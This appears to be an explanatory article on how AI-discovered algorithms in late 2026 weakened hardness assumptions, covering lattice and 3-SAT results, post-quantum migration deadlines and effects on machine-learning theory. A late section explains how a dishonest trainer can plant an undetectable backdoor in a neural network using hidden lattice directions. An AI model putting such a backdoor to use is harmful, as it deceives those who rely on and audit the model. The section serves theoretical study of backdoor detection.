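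Anthropic's algorithm has a similar problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm turns a formula into a network in which every two nodes share a string of bits, then repeatedly merges groups of nodes. Each level of merging divides the exponent by a constant, about 1.4 in the version Majdoddin analyses, but squares the number of nodes required. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the required number of nodes to the fourth power, so a network of 10 nodes would have to grow to 10,000, and then to 10^16 for another halving.

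With Claude's help, Majdoddin improved the algorithm's details and estimated when it would overtake the best earlier ones. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover point fell from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. For general 3-SAT formulas, it fell to about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also estimated that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could overtake the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Better constants would therefore not make the method practical, and a useful successor would have to work differently.

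The refutation also doesn't rule out a slightly weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(n^0.99) steps. Such an algorithm would be much faster than the new ones for large n, and nobody has found one. Brunner and colleagues show that many conclusions drawn from ETH need only a tiny change if the weaker hypothesis is true. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, since the new algorithms take far more than polynomial time.

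### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. The arithmetic wraps around, as in Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose that it wraps at 17 and the secret is x = 3, y = 5. The attacker sees

2x + 7y ≈ 8 and 4x + y ≈ 16.

The true values are 7 and 0, so each right-hand side is off by one. Solving the equations as if they were exact gives x = 4 and y = 0, which is far from the secret. With a few more equations, the attacker could try all 289 possible pairs and keep the one that nearly fits every equation. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many possibilities to try, and the usual methods for solving linear equations fail because of the errors.

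The possible lists of exact answers form a lattice, which is a regular grid in many dimensions. The attacker knows a point that is close to the grid but not on it, and finding the nearest grid point reveals the secret.

An encryption scheme based on plain LWE needs large keys. With 512 unknowns and 512 equations, there are 262,144 coefficients. Module lattices reduce this by adding symmetry. Each number in the equations becomes a list of n numbers, and multiplication is defined so that a single list determines an n-by-n block of coefficients. The list is the first row of the block, and each later row shifts the previous one by one place and changes the sign of the number that wraps around, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes −4, 1, 2, 3. The length n is called the degree, and the number of lists in the secret is the rank, k. LWE with this symmetry is called Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE if the rank is 1.

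ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, uses degree 256. At its lowest security level, ML-KEM-512, the rank is 2. The secret still consists of 512 numbers, but the table has only two rows of two lists, 1,024 numbers in total. ML-DSA, a signature standard, also uses module lattices of degree 256.

The symmetry might also help an attacker. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks make essentially no use of it and treat a structured lattice like an unstructured one of the same size. Estimates of the standards' security therefore depended on the symmetry giving attackers no significant advantage.

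### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of Claude and proofs formalised in Lean. One of them describes a quantum algorithm that takes advantage of the symmetry. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers, had seen the results in advance. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Module-LWE, in roughly

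n^(poly(k) log n)

steps, where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed while the degree grows, this is n^(O(log n)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Cryptographers had expected the cost to grow much faster.

The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards reach higher security levels by increasing the rank while keeping the degree at 256, but the theorem's speed-up comes from increasing the degree. The rank appears in the exponent, so a higher rank makes the attack slower.

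The attack needs far more computation than the alarming 2^64 operations that n^(log n) gives at n = 256, because the formula leaves out a constant and the effect of the rank, both of which are in the exponent. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. Even on assumptions that favoured the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or the smallest version of ML-DSA. If the number of operations is written as n^(c log n), c has to be more than 15 at this size. CIRG calls the new algorithm galactic because the best earlier attacks need far less computation and are already far from practical.

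The result still counts against structured lattices. Before November, years of research had not turned the symmetry into a serious advantage against these systems. Cryptographers now know that it helps a quantum attacker when the degree is large enough, but they still have to find out how large. CIRG expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the resources needed for an attack at degree 256. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and take slightly less than exponential time.

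Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. CIRG writes that some of the findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured lattices. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured.

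CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. A strong attacker examined both structured and unstructured lattices and made progress only on the structured ones, which is stronger evidence than a search that found nothing in either. How much stronger depends on how hard Claude tried to attack the unstructured systems. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which attacks they tried, which systems they failed to weaken, and how much effort they spent on each.

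### Weaknesses that nobody has described

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

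The statement doesn't name any algorithm or say what resources an attack would need, what kind of computer it would require, or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries are practical breaks, asymptotic refutations or weakenings.

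### Exploited structure

The attacks on SIKE, Rainbow and the module-lattice standards used structure that the designers had added to a more general problem. SIKE's users published extra points so that they could agree on a key. Rainbow had a second layer and module lattices have symmetry, both for efficiency. None of these attacks broke the more general problem. This is a good reason to prefer schemes with less structure when an application can accommodate the larger keys, though it doesn't prove that those schemes are safe.

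Nobody designed 3SUM or 3-SAT to be useful to honest users, and the hypotheses about them required only that some inputs be hard, so the new algorithms had to work on every input, which they do. However, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were much easier to refute than the claim that a cipher is secure, because each specified an exact exponent and left no margin. Lowering the exponent by 0.0008 was enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, whereas few people would worry about an attack that reduced the work of breaking AES by 1.6%.

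### How much did earlier failures to find an attack prove?

SIKE's method of agreeing on keys was 11 years old when Castryck and Decru broke it, and Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken. Few people had studied either closely compared with the number who have tried to factor large numbers since RSA appeared in 1977. Short scrutiny is a less convincing explanation for the failures of 2026, because ETH had been a central hypothesis for 27 years and theorists had been basing conclusions on the hardness of 3SUM since at least 1995.

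In two of these cases, the key tool had been published long before. Kani's theorem was 14 years old when researchers proposed SIKE's method in 2011. The algorithm for 3SUM builds on Coppersmith's work from 1982 and an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Decades of failed attempts show that a problem resists the methods people tried, but they may not have tried one already published in a neighbouring field. An AI system that knows both fields and can work through millions of tokens on a single idea is well placed to find such connections.

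Two earlier results had also suggested that n² might not be the true limit for 3SUM. One was that about n log² n comparisons are enough to solve it, ignoring the work of choosing which comparisons to make. The other was a way to prove that no three of the numbers add up to zero, with a proof that can be checked in about n^1.5 steps. Satisfiability had no comparable results, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams took this as a sign that it might be harder to attack, but ETH failed within the month.

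Defenders also had different amounts of time to respond in these cases. Castryck and Decru's attack was practical as soon as they published it, so SIKE users had no safe period in which to switch to something else. The module-lattice algorithm would have to use at least 2^872 times fewer operations to reach 2^128 at ML-KEM's lowest security level. Majdoddin's work on 3-SAT shows that such figures can fall enormously in a few days and still leave an algorithm useless. The number of clauses fell from 2^33858 to 2^420, which is still too many to write down.

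## Why are failed assumptions revised instead of abandoned, and how is it done?

Cryptographers revise failed assumptions because they could offer very little without hardness assumptions. Without them, Shannon's bound would require a website and each of its customers to share a secret key as long as everything they ever send each other, and digital signatures would be impossible.

Reductions also limit the damage when an assumption fails. A reduction bases a system's security guarantee on the hardness of a particular problem, so if that problem turns out to be easy, cryptographers know which systems have lost their guarantee. Shor's algorithm removed the guarantee from systems that rely on factoring or discrete logarithms, but it did not affect AES or signatures built only from hash functions, which compress a message of any length into a short fingerprint. A system that loses its guarantee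 may still be secure, but the reduction is no longer a reason to think so.

### Assumptions that someone can test

In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could disprove them. An assumption is falsifiable if a referee can set a challenge and efficiently check whether an attacker has met it. For factoring, the referee multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product. Anyone who finds the primes quickly, and can do so again with new numbers, has refuted the assumption.

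Some protocols rely on assumptions that nobody can test this way. Suppose an attacker receives g and h = g^a mod p, where a is secret, and must produce a pair of numbers in which the second is the first raised to the power a. One way is to pick any number c and output g^c and h^c. The assumption is that anyone who produces such a pair must know c. A referee who knows a can check the pair but can't check whether the attacker knows c. To refute the assumption, someone would have to prove that no efficient method can extract c from the attacker's program, which is itself a claim about hardness.

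In a 2016 position paper, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai argued that cryptographers should state assumptions independently of the systems that use them, because falsifiability alone isn't enough. The assumption "my new cipher is secure" is falsifiable, but using it to prove the cipher secure would be circular, and few people will spend years on a problem that matters to only one cipher. Factoring and learning with errors are stated independently of any one system, so each failed attack on one of them is evidence that many systems are secure.

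### Is this only a record of failed attacks?

The evidence for these assumptions is still that people have tried to break them and failed. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI might break them.

A rough calculation shows how AI changes the value of past failures. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened. If a problem has survived n equal units of effort, the rule puts the chance that it falls during the next m units at

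m/(n + m + 1).

If a problem has survived 50 years of research at a steady pace, its chance of being broken in the next year is 1/52, or about 2%. If AI systems do another 50 years' worth of research in that year, the chance rises to 50/101, or about 50%. This estimate is crude because it ignores everything about the problem except how long it has lasted. But it shows why an assumption's age is less reassuring when the effort spent attacking it suddenly increases.

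By the same rule, a problem that survives that year has withstood 100 units of effort, so its chance of being broken in another year at the old pace drops to about 1%. AI can therefore build up evidence for an assumption much faster than people did, provided that the companies running the systems report their failed attempts.

Successful attackers may also keep quiet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, already knew about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Only people with access to classified information can answer. Because a public record of failures leaves out secret successes, assumptions look somewhat safer than they are.

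The objection is most serious for public-key encryption, which needs problems with enough structure for honest users to exploit, while ciphers such as AES need less structure. If every public-key assumption failed but good ciphers remained secure, people could still encrypt, though they would have to exchange keys in person or through someone they both trusted. The objection is a good reason not to depend on any single assumption. Two of the four kinds of revision described below, switching to a different problem and using a hybrid, address it directly.

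### Larger parameters

The simplest revision is to keep the problem and use bigger numbers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot yet upgrade. The number field sieve's formula gives about 2^139 operations for a 3,072-bit key and 2^117 for a 2,048-bit key, so an attacker with ordinary computers would have to do roughly four million times as much work.

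The longer key would give little extra protection against a quantum attacker, because Shor's algorithm needs only about 3.4 times as many gates to break it. With standard arithmetic, the key's owner also needs about 3.4 times as long to decrypt. Larger parameters are a good remedy only when the attacker's work grows much faster than the user's.

### A stronger attacker

Cryptographers can also change the definition of security. Post-quantum definitions keep the games described earlier and still assume that honest users have ordinary computers, but they let the attacker run a quantum computer for polynomial time.

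This means rechecking every old proof. The reduction for the stretched-key cipher still works. It runs the attacker's program once, so if that program needs a quantum computer, the reduction becomes a quantum attack on the generator. The cipher is therefore secure against quantum attackers if the generator is.

Other proofs run the attacker, return it to an earlier point and run it again with a different question. This technique may not work on a quantum attacker because, in general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one can change it. Cryptographers had to find new arguments for schemes whose proofs relied on the technique, even where the underlying problem was still hard.

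### A different problem

When larger numbers aren't enough to restore security, cryptographers look for a different hard problem. NIST asked for post-quantum designs in 2016, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six standardisation conferences between April 2018 and September 2025. Researchers broke SIKE and Rainbow during this process, before either became a standard. Finding such weaknesses is the purpose of a public competition.

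NIST published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on module lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, produces signatures using only hash functions. If someone broke module lattices, users would still have a standard for signatures but would need a replacement for agreeing on keys. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for this purpose.

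### Hybrids

A hybrid uses two systems together, so an attacker has to break both. Suppose two people agree on one key, K1, using elliptic curves, and another, K2, using ML-KEM. They XOR the two keys, as a one-time pad XORs a key with a message, and encrypt their messages with the result, K1 ⊕ K2. An eavesdropper who learns K2 but knows nothing about K1 still can't tell the combined key from random bits.

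A reduction makes this precise. Suppose that a program A can distinguish the hybrid's key from a random string. A second program, B, uses A to attack the elliptic-curve exchange alone:

1. B receives the public messages of an elliptic-curve exchange and a string r, which is either the resulting key K1 or random.
2. B carries out an ML-KEM exchange with itself, so it knows K2.
3. B gives A the public messages of both exchanges, together with r ⊕ K2.
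4. B repeats A's answer.

A receives a real hybrid key if r is K1 and a random string if r is random, so B has exactly the same advantage as A. The same argument with the two exchanges swapped turns A into an attack on ML-KEM. Anyone who can break the hybrid can therefore break each part, which means the hybrid is secure if either part is.

This simple combination protects only against eavesdroppers. Suppose an attacker has broken ML-KEM and can also send altered messages and learn the resulting keys. The attacker keeps the elliptic-curve message, replaces the ML-KEM message with one for their own key, K3, and learns K1 ⊕ K3. Since they know K3, they can work out K1 and then the original key. Practical designs prevent this by feeding both keys and the exchanged messages into a hash function or something similar, so that altering any message produces an unrelated key.

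A hybrid of this kind requires little extra data. The public key in the middle version of ML-KEM is 1,184 bytes long, and a common elliptic-curve exchange adds only 32. NIST has also made hybrids easier for governments to buy. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 transition report confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can pass its validation scheme.

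How much a hybrid helps depends on its parts. Elliptic curves offer no protection against a large quantum computer, so against that attacker a hybrid of elliptic curves and ML-KEM is only as strong as ML-KEM. If two systems each had a 5% chance of failing independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But one AI system might be good at attacking both, and then the chance could be much closer to 5%. For this reason, CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations.

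### Designs that allow replacement

All of these revisions are easier if engineers can change one algorithm without rebuilding the whole system. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, describes this "cryptographic agility" as the ability to replace algorithms quickly if AI finds new mathematical shortcuts. Operators first need a list of where they use each algorithm. They also need a safe way to install updates. Some equipment has none, so its encryption can't change until someone replaces the hardware.

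Supporting several algorithms creates a risk, because an attacker may trick both sides into choosing the weakest. In 2015 researchers described the Logjam attack, in which someone on the network could make browsers and servers use 512-bit keys. Servers still accepted these short keys because of US export rules from the 1990s. A design that lets operators replace algorithms is therefore safe only if they also remove the old ones.

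### Why recorded traffic makes this urgent

According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned in a December 2026 notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Replacing an algorithm doesn't protect information they have already collected.

The mathematician Michele Mosca summarised the problem in an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some secrets will come out too early if

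x + y > z.

Suppose an organisation needs each message to stay secret for 10 years, and its migration to new encryption will take 8 years, starting at the end of 2026. The last message under the old encryption goes out at the end of 2034 and has to stay secret until the end of 2044. The organisation is safe only if no attacker can break the old encryption within 18 years of the start of the migration.

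Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, and replacing the encryption takes eight years from the end of 2026. If an attacker can break the old encryption after 12 years, at the end of 2038, messages sent between the end of 2028 and the end of 2034 would be exposed before their 10 years are up. Finishing the migration in two years would protect all of them. If the attacker needs only seven years, however, even migrating overnight would be too late for messages sent during the three years before the end of 2026.

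Nobody knows z, the time until any practical attack exists. Most discussions of the inequality treat it as the time until a large quantum computer exists, but a new algorithm for ordinary computers could also shorten it without warning. Hybrids reduce this risk for traffic recorded from now on, because an attacker couldn't read it until both parts were broken.

Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because attackers who forge a signature next year can't use it to log in to a system last year, so they gain little by recording today's logins. But a car or satellite that accepts updates signed under an old scheme may remain in use for decades, and attackers could forge updates for it as soon as they broke the scheme.

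### Deadlines set in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the US government's migration to post-quantum cryptography. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that the most important systems must use post-quantum key agreement by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Matishak and Martin give 2035 as agencies' deadline for finishing the whole migration. The order also requires each agency to name someone to lead the work and calls for a pilot project by the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

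NIST's timetable applies to anyone who follows its standards. Its final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), covers both the old systems and their replacements. Ivezic explains that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every key size after 2030, which means they will still be allowed but users will have to accept the risk. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will forbid them after 2035.

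Some companies plan to move sooner. In March 2026, Google set a date of 2029, according to Sabin. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

The table's last column applies the reasoning behind Mosca's inequality to these dates. It shows how long the old encryption would have to last to protect a 10-year secret sent just before each deadline.

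| Who and what | Deadline | Old encryption must last until |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | mid-2027 | mid-2037 |
| Google | 2029 | 2039 |
| Most important US federal systems, keys | end of 2030 | end of 2040 |
| Most important US federal systems, signatures | end of 2031 | does not apply |
| Remaining US federal systems | 2035 | 2045 |

National security systems follow separate rules. All new purchases for them must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

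### The warnings of December 2026

Two sets of AI discoveries put these plans under pressure within a few days. Anthropic published its theoretical attack on module lattices on 30 November, two weeks after giving the results to members of CIRG. Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the government about other weaknesses, which neither company has described publicly.

After the lattice results, CIRG recommended that organisations continue to migrate. An attacker would need far fewer quantum resources to break the old systems than to use Anthropic's method against the new ones, so waiting would be riskier. CIRG also advised adopting the highest security level that each application can support, and urged NIST and similar bodies to standardise more public-key systems with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

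On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration, and called the discoveries of the undisclosed weaknesses a "significant threat" to encryption, as The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports. The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a milder joint statement, which said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected systems.

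The government and its own agency probably disagree less than Kobie (2026) suggests in *Confused by warnings?*, since the NSA signed both warnings. The NSA's own notice was for people who protect military and classified information, which often has to stay secret for decades. The joint statement was meant to reassure everyone else that their bank accounts were not in immediate danger. By Mosca's inequality, a weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years is already an emergency for the first group, while most of the second can fix it in an ordinary upgrade.

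The NSA also told operators in published guidance to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not describe these methods as broken or weakened.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster migration (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), as did British and Australian agencies (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). On 3 December NIST said that it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old ones, so its October dates may not last long.

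### Who should know about a new attack?

Nobody outside a small circle knows which systems the undisclosed weaknesses affect, but Soghoian collects several guesses. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Meanwhile, the value of Bitcoin, which relies on an elliptic curve, fell sharply.

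Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them" and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But they are withholding their methods and adding safeguards so that their models don't help customers develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

Goldwasser (2026) supports this kind of caution in an article of 4 December, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She accepts that companies may need to delay publishing an attack while others prepare for it, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that open scrutiny makes cryptography strong, and that stopping legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in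 cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

The US government may already have asked for such a slowdown. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic's pause began in October. If so, the company still published its lattice papers at the end of November. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings.

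*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, but adds that it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources similarly cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

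If those estimates are right, secrecy might give defenders about three months. That can help them through the first stage of an upgrade, but it isn't enough time for Anthropic and OpenAI to finish their own migrations, let alone for a government that has until 2030 to move its most important systems. The two companies also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

Pausing the research also stops the failed attacks that would support the new standards. Companies could report those failures, as CIRG has asked, without giving anyone a working attack. If an attack succeeded, the company could publish a zero-knowledge proof of it, as the paper on elliptic-curve cryptocurrencies did for its quantum circuits. Defenders would then learn which system to replace without the method being revealed, but attackers would also learn which system to study.

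## Which results about machine learning depend on assumptions that have been weakened?

Some theorems about classifiers hold only if a particular problem is hard, so they can fail if that assumption is wrong. Few have failed so far. Those affected are mainly precise estimates of how long it takes to verify or train a neural network, because they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives one such estimate for verification, and *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) gives one for training.

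| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors lie close to most inputs, for some kinds of data | None | Proved | Everything |
| A classifier can resist fast attackers only (Garg and colleagues) | One-way functions, and exponentially hard ones for short signatures | Unrefuted | Everything |
| Robust learning can be hard for learners that use only averages (Bubeck and colleagues) | None | Proved | Everything |
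| Robust learning can be hard for every fast learner (Bubeck and colleagues) | Quadratic residuosity | False for quantum computers, open for ordinary ones | The conclusion, through Degwekar and colleagues' version |
| White-box backdoors can be undetectable | Continuous learning with errors | Unrefuted | Everything |
| Fast defenders can fail to recognise triggers (Christiano and colleagues) | One-way functions and secure program scrambling | Unrefuted, but the best-supported scrambling uses elliptic curves | The result for ordinary computers |
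| Mitigation can work where detection fails (Gluch and Goldwasser) | Strongly unforgeable signatures, short proofs, special homomorphic encryption | Unrefuted, but hard to test | Everything |
| Exact verification has no fast general method | P ≠ NP | Open | Everything |
| Verification time grows as n^Ω(d) for d inputs (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | False | A weaker bound |
| Time bounds for training small networks (*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*) | Gap-ETH, or a hypothesis about dense subgraphs | Gap-ETH is false | NP-hardness |

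### Replacing a broken signature scheme

Garg and colleagues' classifier checks a digital signature on each input, so anyone who can forge signatures can defeat it. But the designer can use any signature scheme that is secure for one signature per key, because every input has its own key. If a quantum computer broke the original scheme, the designer could switch to Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme, which needs only a one-way function. To sign a 256-bit fingerprint of an input, the signer prepares two random strings for each bit and publishes the hashes of all 512. The signature reveals one string from each pair, depending on whether that bit is 0 or 1.

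This stops fast attackers, but Garg and colleagues also need to show that an unlimited attacker can succeed by changing only a few bits, which requires short signatures. In the earlier example, the signature had 500 bits and the attacker could change 1,000. A Lamport signature made with 256-bit strings has 65,536 bits, so the argument that an unlimited attacker succeeds would no longer work. The defence would be as strong as before, but to prove that computing power makes a difference, the designer would have to use longer inputs and let the attacker change more bits.

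Garg and colleagues use exponentially hard one-way functions for this, but a weaker assumption would be enough. Suppose that inverting a function on k-bit inputs takes 2^√k steps. With k = (log n)^4, a forger needs 2^((log n)²) steps, or n^(log n), which is more than any polynomial, while the signature's length is still only a power of log n. The refutation of ETH gives a slightly faster way to invert functions that very small circuits can compute, but the exponent is still almost proportional to the input length, so inversion takes far more than 2^√k steps.

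### Hidden directions and lattices

The white-box backdoor depends on a variant of learning with errors that replaces whole numbers with points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions. The points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction and follow the bell curve exactly in every other direction. The dishonest trainer uses these points as the network's supposedly random directions. The layers lie at 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, so adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns and reverses its sign.

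Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient way to detect such layers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard problems on lattices in general, including those with no special symmetry. According to CIRG, Anthropic's quantum algorithm doesn't work on unstructured lattices, so the backdoor is as hard to detect as it was before November. A dishonest trainer would also have little reason to use structured lattices, because their main advantage is smaller keys and the key here is a single direction.

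### Quadratic residues and short proofs

Bubeck and colleagues' proof that robust learning can be hard for every fast learner relies on the factors of a number N staying secret. Shor's algorithm can find those factors, so the proof no longer covers learners with a quantum computer. The task may still be hard for them, because the examples don't include N. Using an ordinary pseudorandom generator would not repair the proof, since even the designer would then have no fast classifier. Degwekar and colleagues' construction also supports the conclusion that robust learning can be hard, and it needs only one-way functions.

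Their earlier bound, for learners that use only averages, needs no assumption, so it cannot fail in this way. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for such results after the year's refutations. Nobody can yet prove that any problem in NP requires circuits of more than linear size, so researchers prove bounds for restricted kinds of computation that still include natural algorithms. The bound for learners that use only averages is one example, since it covers gradient descent.

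Gluch and Goldwasser's separation between mitigation and detection assumes the most, because it uses signatures, fully homomorphic encryption and short proofs. The signatures can be built from one-way functions. Known methods of fully homomorphic encryption rely on learning with errors. The efficient ones use the structured version, which Anthropic's algorithm applies to in theory, but designers can use unstructured lattices instead. The short proofs are harder to justify. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that no standard reduction can base short proofs for all NP statements on a falsifiable assumption. So there may be no challenge that an attacker could win to show that the assumption behind these proofs is false.

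### Verification without ETH

The NP-hardness of verification never depended on ETH. It holds even for networks with one hidden layer, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). The theorem about noisy weights mentioned earlier doesn't depend on ETH either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) assumes only that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every NP problem.

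A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and its output is linear within each one, so each region is easy to check. One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can create about 8 × 10^12 regions with 5 inputs and 3 × 10^23 with 10. Checking every region takes about n^d steps for n neurons and d inputs, and Froese and colleagues showed that no method can do much better if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds.

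Froese and colleagues started from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Each point has one of k colours, and the task is to find one point of each colour such that all k are joined to each other. They built a network with one input per colour, whose value selects a point of that colour. The points are numbered so that every pair has a different sum, which lets the network detect a joined pair from the sum of two inputs. The network's maximum output is k plus the number of pairs of colours if the required group exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. With three colours, the maximum is 6 if the group exists and at most 5 otherwise. Deciding whether the output can exceed 5 therefore solves the three-colour problem. For general k, ETH implied that solving the graph problem takes about n^k steps.

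Without ETH, two fallbacks remain:

- The standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1] states that no algorithm finds k mutually joined points in F(k)·n^c steps, where F is any computable function and c doesn't depend on k. ETH implied this assumption, but refuting ETH doesn't refute it. Froese and colleagues' reduction then rules out verification in F(d)·n^c steps. It still allows n^√d, which for 25 inputs means n^5 instead of n^25.
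- Szeider has proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis, about finding one point in each row of a square grid so that all of them are joined. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, it implies the old bound for finding k joined points, and so would restore the verification bound in full.

Researchers have had only weeks to scrutinize the k × k Clique Hypothesis under that name. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted a related hypothesis, about structures whose connections join three or more points, with an algorithm that cuts the exponent by a constant factor. The k × k Clique Hypothesis could withstand an improvement of that size, but the refutation is a reason not to treat the restored bound as settled.

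### Slightly smaller exponents

Other estimates can be repaired with a slightly weaker hypothesis that survived the refutation of ETH. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990 as the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out solving formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−δ)) steps for any constant δ above zero. Brunner and colleagues give a general rule. If a proof turns a formula of size s into a problem of size N = s^b, ETH excluded running times whose exponent grows more slowly than N^(1/b), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes exponents up to N^(1/b − δ).

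Soltanalian encodes a formula as a network with four neurons per clause, so b is 1. ETH would have implied that some networks with N neurons take 2^(cN) steps to verify, for some constant c. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an algorithm that verifies every network in 2^(N^0.99) steps. For a million neurons, N^0.99 is about 870,000, so the exponent changes little. But the rule cannot distinguish bounds whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, and some theorems were about such differences.

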